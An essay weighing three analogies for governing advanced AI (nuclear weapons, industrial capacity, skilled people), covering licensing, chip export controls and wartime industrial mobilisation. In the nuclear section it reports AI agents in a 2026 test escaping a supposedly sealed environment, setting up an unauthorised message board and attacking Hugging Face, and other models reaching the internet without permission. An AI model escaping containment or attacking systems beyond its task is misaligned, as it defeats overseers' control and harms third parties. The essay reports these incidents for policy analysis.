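# Nuclear Weapons, Industrial Capacity or Human Capital: Three Comparisons for Advanced AI and What Follows from Each

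## What the three comparisons claim and how an argument from analogy works

Advanced AI means AI systems at or near the present frontier and the more capable ones that people expect to follow. Politicians, company heads and researchers who argue over how to treat it often start by comparing it to something older. Some liken it to nuclear weapons, some to a new form of industrial capacity, and some to a large supply of skilled people. The choice matters because each comparison suggests governing AI the way states already govern the older thing. States guard nuclear weapons, tax and regulate factories, and mostly let educated people work for whom they like.

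Developers train a model by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, as it processes very large amounts of data. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Most jobs require more than the weights. A bank that wants a model to check loan applications, or an army that wants one to read satellite pictures, has to add data, instructions, software tools and equipment, which are together called scaffolding.

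### The three comparisons

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make present AI systems possible, has likened an AI takeover to a nuclear war because everybody loses in both. Other people who compare AI with nuclear weapons are thinking of the power the bomb gave the first states that had it, or of how governments kept it from most other states. They tend to favour secrecy, state control and non-proliferation, which aims to keep a dangerous capability from spreading to more holders. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, mentions proposals for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and for a government programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

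Industrial capacity is the factories, machinery, energy, supply chains and know-how that let an economy produce many kinds of goods, including weapons. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok says the choice between this comparison and the nuclear one depends on how much scaffolding a model needs before it serves a military purpose. People who favour the industrial comparison usually regard AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Every modern army depends on it, yet governments have regulated it mainly as a public utility.

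Human capital is the knowledge and skill that make people's work productive. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, drew on this idea in 2024 when he described future AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a later interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why China and America could not both have one. The question is natural when AI is compared to talent, since one country's scientists do not stop another country from training its own.

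The same person can be associated with two of the comparisons. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, attributes to Amodei the belief that AI is akin to a nuclear weapon, but immediately adds that the matter is more complicated. An investor's summary is weak evidence of what Amodei thinks. Still, anyone who accepted both the nuclear weapons and human capital comparisons would face an awkward choice, because governments lock up warheads but not geniuses, and neither comparison settles which practice to follow.

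### The form of the argument

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, an online guide to such comparisons, gives a simple example. Cigarettes may do more harm than good, and governments regulate them. AI may also do more harm than good, so governments should regulate AI. In general form, a known case B has a feature C, a new case A is similar enough to B in the relevant ways, and therefore A should have C too.

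Nearly all the difficulty is in the word "relevant". Written out in full, the argument needs four lines:

- B has the properties P1 to Pn, and B has the feature C.
- P1 to Pn are what produced C in B.
- A has P1 to Pn, and nothing else about A prevents C.
- So A should have C.

People who argue from analogy usually state the first and third lines and skip the second. The feature C may be a fact, for instance that the first holder of a weapon gained a great lead over its rivals. It may also be a policy that worked, in which case the second line is a claim about why it worked. For example, the harm cigarettes do explains why governments wanted to regulate them, but age limits, packet warnings and tobacco duty work because smokers buy a physical product from a shop. Somebody who runs downloaded weights at home makes no such purchase, so the analogy gives some support to regulating AI but almost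 none to regulating it through these measures.

Similarities strengthen an argument from analogy only if they bear on its conclusion. Hatz found that people who compare AI with nuclear technology commonly cite its transformative potential, its civil and military uses, its origin in a scientific breakthrough and its strategic importance. Radio had all four properties, and governments share out its frequencies by treaty, but they never built a non-proliferation regime around the transmitter. These properties therefore cannot be enough to make such a regime work. *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (Kamel, 2024) describes a property that is more likely to matter, which is that inspectors can measure and track nuclear material. They use fixed "significant quantities" of 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for uranium-235. Kamel doubts that anyone could set a lasting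 threshold for compute, the most tangible ingredient of AI, because better algorithms keep changing how much compute a given capability requires.

### A reactor licence for AI

On 16 May 2023 a US Senate subcommittee questioned three witnesses on AI: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus; and Christina Montgomery of IBM. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He asked Altman whether AI tools should need licences too, and Altman agreed. Near the end, Senator Peter Welch made the same comparison. "You don't build a nuclear reactor without getting a license," he said, according to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He wanted AI systems to be licensed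 and independently tested too. Altman answered, "I think it's a great analogy."

The known case here is a nuclear power station. Graham distinguished nuclear power, which he thought might help against climate change, from the bomb, which he called a cloud over humanity. The phrase "the nuclear analogy" can obscure this distinction, which leads to a very different recommendation because governments license private companies to run reactors but not to own warheads.

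Licensing works for reactors in large part because they are big and expensive. A reactor takes years to build and then stands on one site for decades, so the regulator hears of it before it starts and can find it afterwards. Few firms can build one. The danger is also in the plant itself, so an engineer can examine it directly by inspecting the plant. If the regulator withdraws the licence, the reactor stops, and no copy of it keeps running elsewhere.

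Training a frontier model is partly like this. Altman told the senators that only a few companies would have the resources to train the leading models, and a regulator could plausibly find those companies before they began. He proposed two ways to decide which models need a licence. The easier was a compute threshold, though he accepted that it would have to move as algorithms improved, which is Kamel's difficulty again. He preferred a capability threshold, and gave as examples a model that can change a person's beliefs or behaviour and one that can help create novel biological agents.

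The analogy weakens once training ends, because a model's weights are a file that can be copied. Graham wanted an agency that could put a careless company out of business by taking away its licence. That threat would worry a company that sells access from its own servers, but it would not affect copies of an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The danger also doesn't stay in one place for an inspector to examine. Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out that the same tool can write a joke or produce something like election fraud, and she could not picture a licensing scheme for anything so vast. Altman replied that he wanted licences for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board, and not for what the models of 2023 could do. His version of the analogy therefore depended on a hazard that he expected but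 that existing models did not yet pose.

The remaining argument is narrower than Welch's. The reactor is a fair precedent for a licence to train frontier models if training stays expensive and few companies can do it, but it is a poor precedent for controlling who holds the weights afterwards.

### Seven properties

The same question, which property does the work, applies to all three comparisons. Bombs, industry and skilled people differ on at least seven properties that bear on policy:

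- Generality: a nuclear weapon has one use, while factories and educated people serve nearly every trade.
- Excludability, or how far a holder can keep others from obtaining or using the thing: states have kept the bomb from most countries, can only slow the spread of industry, and lose skills whenever skilled people leave.
- Ease of copying: a second bomb needs its own fissile material, a second factory its own machines, and a second engineer years of schooling.
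- Distance from product to weapon: a finished bomb already is one, a car plant needs retooling before it makes tanks, and an engineer needs a laboratory, a budget and orders.
- All-or-nothing or gradual value: a first working bomb changes a state's position at a stroke, while one more factory or engineer adds a little.
- Number of suppliers: a handful of states make nuclear weapons, thousands of firms make up an industrial base, and every worker supplies his or her own labour.
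- Whether the thing can act or refuse by itself: bombs and machine tools cannot, and employees can take the initiative, object or resign.

All three comparisons fit badly with how AI models can be copied. Hatz reports the view that releasing trained weights has no direct parallel in the nuclear world. It has none among factories either, and teaching a person skills takes years, while a trained model can be downloaded in hours.

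### Whether to argue from analogy at all

Misfits of this kind lead some people to distrust the whole method. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* refers readers to Matthew Barnett, a researcher who thinks arguments about AI should largely stop relying on analogies. His main complaint is that people choose them for the image. For example, people who want to warn that a friendly AI system may turn on its makers compare training it to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may maul its owner once it has grown up. Barnett asks why the animal is never a golden retriever. The chimpanzee example shows that good treatment can fail to produce a safe adult, but it doesn't show whether this is likely for AI, and listeners tend to come away believing that it is.

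Barnett accepts comparisons that explain an idea or show how a speaker pictures something. But he considers them weak evidence unless someone gathers all the relevant past cases, including inconvenient ones, and works out how often the feature in question occurred. Otherwise, he would prefer that people argue directly about how AI systems work and how companies train and use them.

Even an accurate comparison can mislead. Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability without regard to meaning. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) grants that the phrase is literally true in one sense, because training pushes a model to reproduce the probabilities of its training text. But that training objective does not capture everything the model can do, as most people who have used ChatGPT can see. The argument is again missing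 its second line, so the shared property does not establish that the model only repeats what it has read.

Barnett's criticism is right about most analogies in public debate, but his alternative is harder to apply to systems that nobody has built yet. A forecaster who extends present trends also assumes that the coming years will resemble a chosen stretch of the past. Barnett does this himself when he expects society to absorb AI gradually and under growing oversight. Someone who draws an explicit analogy at least names the past case, so an opponent can check it.

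It is better to use several analogies than one. Hatz cites a warning from Zaidi and Dafoe, whose AI governance study she reviews, that the nuclear precedent is a sample of one. Its properties all occur together, so nobody can tell from that case alone which of them made a given policy succeed. A second case that lacks some of those properties helps to identify which ones mattered. Kamel argues for a pluralistic approach on related grounds, and some of the proposals in Hatz's review combine lessons from the IAEA with others from civil aviation, climate science and particle physics. Hatz adds that a mismatch can itself be useful, because it helps to know in advance that a policy that worked for uranium will fail for software.

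The Senate hearing provided material for such a test, although nobody there carried it out. Marcus preferred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a precedent, because a maker of medicines has to show that the benefits outweigh the harms before it gets a licence. Licensing works for medicines even though pills are easy to transport and a competent chemist can copy many of them, so it doesn't require a fixed site or a product that is hard to copy. Reactors and medicines both have a maker whom the regulator can identify and who wants to do business lawfully. A company that sells access to its model fits that description. Senator Cory Booker's example, the car, shows more clearly than reactors or medicines that much of the danger can depend on the user, and governments license drivers as well as setting standards for manufacturers. None of these precedents gives a regulator much control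 over someone who publishes weights anonymously and for free.

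## AI compared with nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy expected 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, according to a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval Politika published in Russian translation. People who want governments to control AI as they control nuclear weapons hope for a similar result, so it matters what kept the number down.

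### Why governments could control the bomb

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, both of which are hard to obtain. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which behaves so similarly that separating the two is difficult and expensive. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Fissile Materials Basics*, calls this separation, known as enrichment, the main barrier to making uranium for weapons. A typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 per cent. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to 90 per cent or more.

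Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state has to make it by irradiating uranium in a reactor and then separate it from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Few states have had the plants to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on an industrial scale. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that reactors, centrifuges, fuel and scientists are fairly easy to notice when they move across borders.

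Inspectors can also weigh the material. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* of 2022 confirms Kamel's "significant quantities" of 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 for uranium-235. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb after the usual losses in processing. The 25 kilograms apply to highly enriched uranium. Below 20 per cent enrichment, the figure rises to 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency estimates that a state with working facilities and tested methods would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into finished metal parts for a bomb, one to three months if it started from spent fuel, and three to twelve months if it started from low-enriched uranium.

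A bomb can be made with less than the IAEA's "significant quantity" of material, though people often read that figure as the minimum, as Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed cutting the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Inspectors try to visit often enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits, so halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections. Moore considers the agency chronically short of money, so member states treat any change as a political matter, and the threshold depends partly on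 the budget. But the physics behind the threshold doesn't change, and the uranium figures have stayed the same since 1980. A compute threshold for AI has no such fixed basis, which is why Kamel doubts that it could last.

A country can also have nuclear electricity without developing the means to make a bomb. Klyman and Piliero describe American arrangements with nearly 50 countries, under which the partner receives reactor fuel and agrees not to enrich uranium itself. Reprocessing has had civilian uses, so they go too far in saying that reprocessing and enrichment to bomb grade have no peaceful purpose. Still, an inspector who finds either one has grounds to ask questions.

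The scarcity of fissile material only partly explains why nuclear weapons have not spread further. According to an account in Minval Politika, South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under intense American pressure, combined with offers of protection and access to markets. Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes of Iraq and Syria. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost, and South Africa built six warheads before dismantling them as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to withstand the pressure, and they got it. The difficulty of making fissile material slowed these programmes and gave other governments time to notice them, but stopping a programme still required a government to act.

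Governments also had Hiroshima and Nagasaki as proof of the danger of nuclear weapons, while AI has had no comparable event. In 2026 several AI companies reported that their models had got out of test environments and onto the internet without permission. The *Foreign Affairs* essay describes these incidents as too remote from most people's lives, and too harmless so far, to sustain political pressure for lasting oversight.

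### Chips, data centres and weights

People who apply the nuclear model to AI usually treat chips as the fissile material, data centres as the enrichment plants and model weights as the finished bomb.

Chips resemble fissile material in some ways. They are physical objects, few firms can make the best ones, and nobody can train an advanced model without them. Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China together had more than two-thirds of the world's compute. However, chips are harder to detect than fissile material because they give off no radiation, as Sastry and colleagues concede in a study of compute governance that Hatz reviews.

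Chips can also be reused. Every further bomb needs more uranium-235, but chips that have finished training one model can start on another the next day, which makes them more like centrifuges than uranium. An inspector who weighs a country's uranium can estimate how many bombs it could build. Counting chips shows how much computing speed the owner has, but the capability of the resulting models also depends on algorithms and data. A bomb-maker needs physical possession of the uranium, whereas a company can rent chips over the internet from a data centre abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes growing interest in Congress, as of January 2026, in restricting this remote access.

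Data centres are a better match for enrichment plants. The ones that train frontier models are large, use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. But at an enrichment plant, an inspector can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring the share of uranium-235 in a sample. Data centres have no equivalent test, because the model that helps chemists find new medicines may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Two of the studies in Hatz's review propose substitutes. Baker thinks that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear arms agreements, provided governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. Hickey wants developers to make permitted and restricted systems technically distinguishable, which would mean engineering a difference that already exists physically between reactor fuel and bomb material.

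The correspondence between weights and a finished bomb is the weakest of the three. A government that controls plutonium controls plutonium bombs because the scarce material is part of each bomb. Model weights don't contain the chips used to train them, so controlling chips does not stop anyone from copying the weights. Chip controls can still somewhat limit the use of those copies, since running them takes computers and running thousands at once takes a great many. Klyman and Piliero note that users can also cheaply remove a model's built-in safeguards by training it a little further on dangerous data.

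Soldiers guard nuclear weapons, and the US Department of Defense uses the word "surety" for keeping them safe, secure and under control. AI companies, by contrast, make money by getting as many people as possible to use their models. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a September 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, mentions modest exceptions: Anthropic at first shared Claude Mythos 5 only with trusted users so that they could fix weaknesses in their own software, and OpenAI delayed the release of its most advanced model.

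The essay's main example is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) in an environment it believed was sealed. The agents set up an unauthorised message board, found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for their task. OpenAI failed to contain its own system, a problem that guards around a warhead don't face because they only have to keep people out.

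### Generality

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, made a more systematic case against the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI is far more general than nuclear technology, that it is harder to keep from others, and that its strategic value increases gradually, while the bomb's is all-or-nothing.

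The hardest point to dispute is that AI has more general uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and fission matters in world politics mainly because of the bomb. Horowitz and Kahn expect the most common uses of AI to be commercial ones and military ones that involve no weapon, such as helping officers to make decisions. Rationing AI would therefore be more disruptive than rationing plutonium, because it would affect hospitals, banks and schools rather than a handful of laboratories and power companies.

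But we can infer little about how dangerous AI is from its generality. Horowitz and Kahn accept that a model might help unskilled people make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but reply that having more physics PhDs also makes such weapons easier to acquire, and that governments do not regulate doctorates the way they regulate weapons. However, a doctorate takes years and trains one person, who may refuse to help, while one model can advise thousands of people at once.

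They also wrote, in June 2025, that it was uncertain whether these risks were real or hypothetical. The attack on Hugging Face a year later showed that AI agents can break into a real company's systems without anyone asking them to, but it does not settle that question because it involved no weapon of mass destruction.

### Excludability

Horowitz and Kahn say that AI has no input as excludable as plutonium or enriched uranium, and that compute comes closest. The chip industry at first seems to be evidence against them, because it depends more heavily on single firms than any part of the uranium trade does. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates the production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The American company Nvidia dominates chip design.

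They give several reasons why this concentration is a poor basis for lasting control. Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up and may eventually succeed. Slightly less advanced know-how is already spreading quickly. Better algorithms can partly make up for weaker chips. If freely available models a little behind the frontier are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, then controlling the frontier leaves most of the important uses uncontrolled. In their view, export controls gain time, and governments must decide how to use it.

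Some chips also get past export controls. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China. Russian firms had obtained Nvidia's H200 chip by late 2025 despite an American ban, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a February 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post predicts that legal sales to China would not end the smuggling, because demand is high enough that smugglers could switch to newer chips. These reports do not establish how many chips get through.

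The loss of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 may be enough for a bomb, but a few crates of smuggled chips are not enough for a frontier training centre, which needs many thousands. Controls on chips can therefore slow a rival down even if a good deal of smuggling gets through. They cannot guarantee the equivalent of what nuclear safeguards aim for, which is to detect the loss of even one significant quantity of material in time.

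American policy has moved away from simply withholding the chips. The United States has barred Nvidia's H100 from China since late 2022. In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule setting conditions for the sales. Independent testers in the United States must check the chips, and Chinese buyers must have procedures for screening their own customers. Nvidia must also ensure an adequate supply at home, the Associated Press reported in Newsday. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

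Permission to sell H200 chips to China has led to little trade. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that an official told a House of Representatives committee on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any there. According to *Export Controls*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Nvidia had licences for limited quantities by May but reportedly expected no meaningful shipments soon, because both governments were imposing restrictions. CSIS adds that the United States has used its chip controls to raise revenue, help domestic industry and bargain over trade, and that the controls have led China to speed up its efforts to make its own chips.

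Governments do not handle fissile material this way. The American government treats the chips as a sensitive export that companies may sell under the right conditions, although Amodei has compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons. China puts obstacles in the way of buying advanced chips, which a state trying to build a bomb would hardly do with plutonium. This makes sense only if China regards the chips as one input among several and expects to replace them with its own.

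Horowitz and Kahn are right about excludability in the long run, but they are too dismissive of it over the next few years. Advanced chips have fewer makers than almost any other good. The comparison with uranium is reasonably accurate about where a government could apply pressure, but it overstates how long that pressure would last.

### Gradual or all-or-nothing value

Even an old, crude nuclear bomb changes how other states treat its owner. Horowitz and Kahn mention the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which followed long-standing fears that Iran might get a first weapon. Aircraft carriers, machine guns and electricity never had this effect. Horowitz and Kahn see AI as similar to these, because its usefulness depends on how well it performs. Klyman and Piliero add that the advantages of AI do not level off, whereas a state that can already destroy its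 enemy gains little from another hundred warheads.

The record so far supports them. No new model has given a company or state a position like the one the United States held in August 1945. A model that is a few years old has also lost most of its value to an army that can get a newer one.

Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field, might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage and so introduce an all-or-nothing effect after all. They reply that superintelligence is an ambiguous and unproven idea, and that AI already has strategic value without it. The reply is reasonable for present systems, but it will not persuade many defenders of the nuclear comparison, because they often have superintelligence in mind. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials regularly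 compare the possible arrival of superintelligence with the birth of nuclear weapons. The two sides disagree about what AI will become, and nuclear history cannot settle that disagreement.

Even if the defenders are right that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals, AI would still be general and its weights would still be easy to copy. Governments would have a much stronger reason to control it but no better means of doing so, and their rivals would have a stronger reason to cheat.

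Acting on the assumption too early also carries a risk. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), warns that equating AI with nuclear attack may bring back the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear arms race.

### The case for the comparison

Hatz defends the comparison without denying these differences. She reviewed 43 studies. To find them, she searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, combining "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then added works from the reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that did not engage closely enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations,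 or only proposed that existing law cover particular uses such as AI weapons.

Hatz sorted studies comparing AI with nuclear technology into four problem areas. Studies of early development look at how scientists and governments first dealt with nuclear technology, including wartime secrecy and the failed Baruch Plan for international control. Studies of security and strategy deal with competition between states. For example, Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that investment in safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Studies of international institutions and agreements often start from the IAEA, usually with reservations. Studies of domestic safety regulation draw on nuclear power stations rather than weapons. They borrow rules that require a developer to show in advance that certain risks stay below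 a set limit, and liability laws that direct claims for an accident to the operator. Hatz finds this last area quite optimistic.

Her central finding is that researchers use the comparison for several purposes that do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons. They borrow the vocabulary of nuclear strategy to describe rivalry between states, and some have adapted it into a theory of deterrence through mutual sabotage. They cite failed nuclear policies as warnings. They also use the ambitious proposals of the 1940s to make similarly ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss.

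Permissive action links are coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Klyman and Piliero recall that the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union. Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, has called for an AI equivalent, meaning a safety technology that each side would want its rival to have. In a study included in Hatz's review, Ding examined when such sharing succeeds and found that more complex technologies require close cooperation and a great deal of trust, since each side risks giving away secrets. This finding is useful to anyone negotiating over AI safety tools, whether or not chips resemble uranium.

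However, the way Hatz chose her studies favours her conclusion. People who see nothing to learn from nuclear history seldom write papers that draw recommendations from it, so her rules were bound to select mostly sympathetic authors. Her review is good evidence that researchers find the comparison productive, but weaker evidence that governments should follow their advice.

The comparison can also draw attention to how few people make these decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the essay in War on the Rocks likens this to the power of company heads such as Altman and Amodei to release a model that might contribute to large-scale harm. The concern is stronger for company heads because they answer mainly to their investors, whereas voters elect the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order.

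Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), writing in *Foreign Policy* in March, objected to the common comparison of AI with electrification or the Industrial Revolution. He preferred the nuclear parallel because both technologies carry systemic risks and call for coordination, and because the early years of both brought brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions. These similarities concern the behaviour of governments and investors, so most of what Horowitz and Kahn say about chips and uranium does not count against them. If they are convincing, there is reason to expect that institutions will react late and that rivals will take risks with each other. But the case for rationing chips like plutonium would need a further argument, since these similarities do not make chips any easier to track.

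## AI compared with industrial capacity

The comparison with electrification, which Chakravorti rejected, leads to a much more relaxed policy than the comparison with nuclear weapons. People who accept it expect AI to matter greatly in war but still want private companies to develop and sell most of it.

### Tabarrok's argument from electricity

Maxwell Tabarrok made this case in 2024 in reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his memo *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would bring "a decisive military advantage", perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. He expected the American government to take over the leading research and the largest data centres, and the few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site by late 2026, 2027 or 2028.

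Tabarrok accepts that spending on AI, the supply of compute and the efficiency of algorithms could each grow a hundredfold, that the resulting models could do every cognitive job, and that armies could not compete without them. But he denies that a government takeover follows. Electricity also spread fast, gave its users a great advantage and became part of every tank and missile, but nobody set up a Manhattan Project for it. Private companies developed it and still produce and consume most of it. He says much the same of steel, explosives, computing and the internet, for which the government is one customer among many. Military importance alone therefore cannot bring a technology under state control.

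He then explains why governments could safely leave these industries alone. A B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but a rival with plenty of both still cannot build one without the right engineers and blueprints, so the government can leave the early stages of production open and guard only the last few. Taking over everything upstream would cost a great deal and protect no further secrets. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state oversees an unusually large part of their supply chain.

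If an AI model likewise needs secret scaffolding before an army can use it, officials can guard the scaffolding instead of the model. Tabarrok concedes that Aschenbrenner would be right about a model that could carry out any task on command.

Guarding the last steps stops a rival from copying American weapons, but not from designing its own. This matters little with bombers, because access to electricity doesn't give a country aircraft engineers. But access to a very capable model might supply some of the expertise a country lacks.

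The American government has also acted well before the last step. Damon Binder (2026) reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that it placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of the model's hacking abilities, days after its release. The controls covered a general commercial product, which would have been free of controls under Tabarrok's argument. They were temporary, though, and fell far short of a takeover.

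### Patel's argument from industrialisation

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel compares AI to something larger than electricity, calling it "closer to the process of industrialization itself", with thousands of uses in every part of the economy. He was answering the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had argued that if a private company built nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company.

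Patel applies the same reasoning to the Industrial Revolution, which also changed the balance of power. That reasoning would have entitled governments to requisition any factory and ruin any manufacturer who refused to cooperate, and he says free societies did not industrialise that way. Industry did make possible aerial bombardment, chemical weapons and eventually the atomic bomb. In his account, governments banned and regulated those weapons and left the rest of industry free. He wants them to treat AI similarly, by prohibiting destructive uses such as cyberattacks and limiting the state's own use of it, especially for mass surveillance.

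Patel's examples support him unevenly. Governments agreed in 1925 not to use chemical weapons in war, and a 1993 convention banned making them. But the convention also requires civilian chemical plants to declare certain substances and admit inspectors, so banning one use of chemistry meant regulating ordinary factories too. Aerial bombing spread with few effective limits and killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the Second World War. Governments controlled nuclear weapons mainly by controlling uranium and plutonium, the approach he rejects for AI. These cases show that states can restrain a dangerous industrial product without seizing all of industry, but they give much less reason to think that rules on use will be enough by themselves.

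Patel's other reason is that several companies can build frontier models, so if one refuses to work with a government, the government can go to another. He concedes that this could change, and agrees that if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and its lead were insurmountable, it should not be a private company. He and Aschenbrenner therefore disagree largely about how many competitors there will be.

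### Factories in wartime

Both arguments fit peacetime better than war. In December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, President Wilson took control of the country's railways, which had failed to clear a huge backlog of freight. The government ran them as a single system and paid the owners a guaranteed return based on their earlier earnings. It returned the railways in March 1920, more than a year after the fighting ended.

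President Roosevelt went further in January 1942, when he created the War Production Board. The board could tell companies what to make and decide who received scarce materials. Within weeks it stopped civilian car production, and the car makers turned to tanks, trucks and aircraft. It later divided steel, copper and aluminium between military and civilian users. Most companies stayed privately owned and made profits, but the government paid for many of the new plants and often owned them. The board closed in 1945.

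So the powers that Patel presents as absurd are close to those the American government used in 1942, and in those years the government was much more than the ordinary customer Tabarrok describes. Patel mentions that the Defense Production Act, under which the Pentagon has threatened Anthropic, dates from the Korean War. But these powers had limits. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress and did not have it.

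Some democracies also took over industries in peacetime. Between 1947 and 1951, the British government nationalised coal, the railways, electricity, gas and steel. It did so for economic and social reasons and did not try to keep electrical technology secret, so public ownership is possible without secrecy or non-proliferation. Wartime mobilisation also differed from nuclear control. The War Production Board wanted more factories to make more aircraft, and it spread production methods among companies that had never built aircraft.

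The history therefore supports a weaker conclusion than either writer draws. Governments usually leave industry in private hands, but in an emergency even democratic ones take the power to direct it. They gave up most of that power because the wars ended. A government that treats competition with China over AI as an emergency would have no such obvious moment to give it up.

### Ding's theory of national power

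Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, uses industrial history to study which countries gain from a new technology. He thinks the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy gains the most, while many scholars look for the country that invents it or dominates the most exciting new industry. He explained the theory in an interview with Jordan Schneider, *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, where "GPTs" stands for general-purpose technologies.

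A general-purpose technology strengthens a country by raising productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of work and capital. It does so only after many industries have made changes of their own. In steam-powered factories, one central engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. To get the full benefit of electricity, owners had to give each machine its own motor and rearrange the building, and somebody had to build power stations. Such changes have often taken four or five decades. A country that makes them faster than its rivals grows faster for a long time and can turn the resulting wealth into military strength.

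Ding supports this with evidence from three industrial revolutions. In the first, Ding attributes Britain's lead over France and the Netherlands to the gradual spread of iron machinery through the whole economy, rather than to the cotton mills and inventors such as James Watt that people usually associate with the period. In Ding's account, Britain managed this because it had more mechanics and machinists with ordinary technical skill.

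In the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, Germany led in advanced chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. American companies spread the manufacture of interchangeable parts from one industry to another, making sewing machines and bicycles by similar methods. Universities across the country, many founded with grants of public land, trained the mechanical engineers who did this work.

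The third was computing. Japan won large shares of the markets for consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and by the late 1980s a poll found that more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet military threat. Japanese productivity reached about 90 per cent of the American level, then stalled in the 1990s. Ding argues that it stalled because Japan trained too few software engineers to spread computers through its other industries. He says the Soviet Union failed in a similar way. It had many scientists and excelled at projects such as Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, but its planned economy was bad at putting new methods into use.

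If Ding is right, a government that concentrates on having the best model has the wrong priority. He recommends training many more people to adapt existing models to particular businesses, partly through community colleges. He would also give small companies and less prominent universities better access to compute. Restricting access to models could even weaken the country that does it, if its own companies then adopt AI more slowly.

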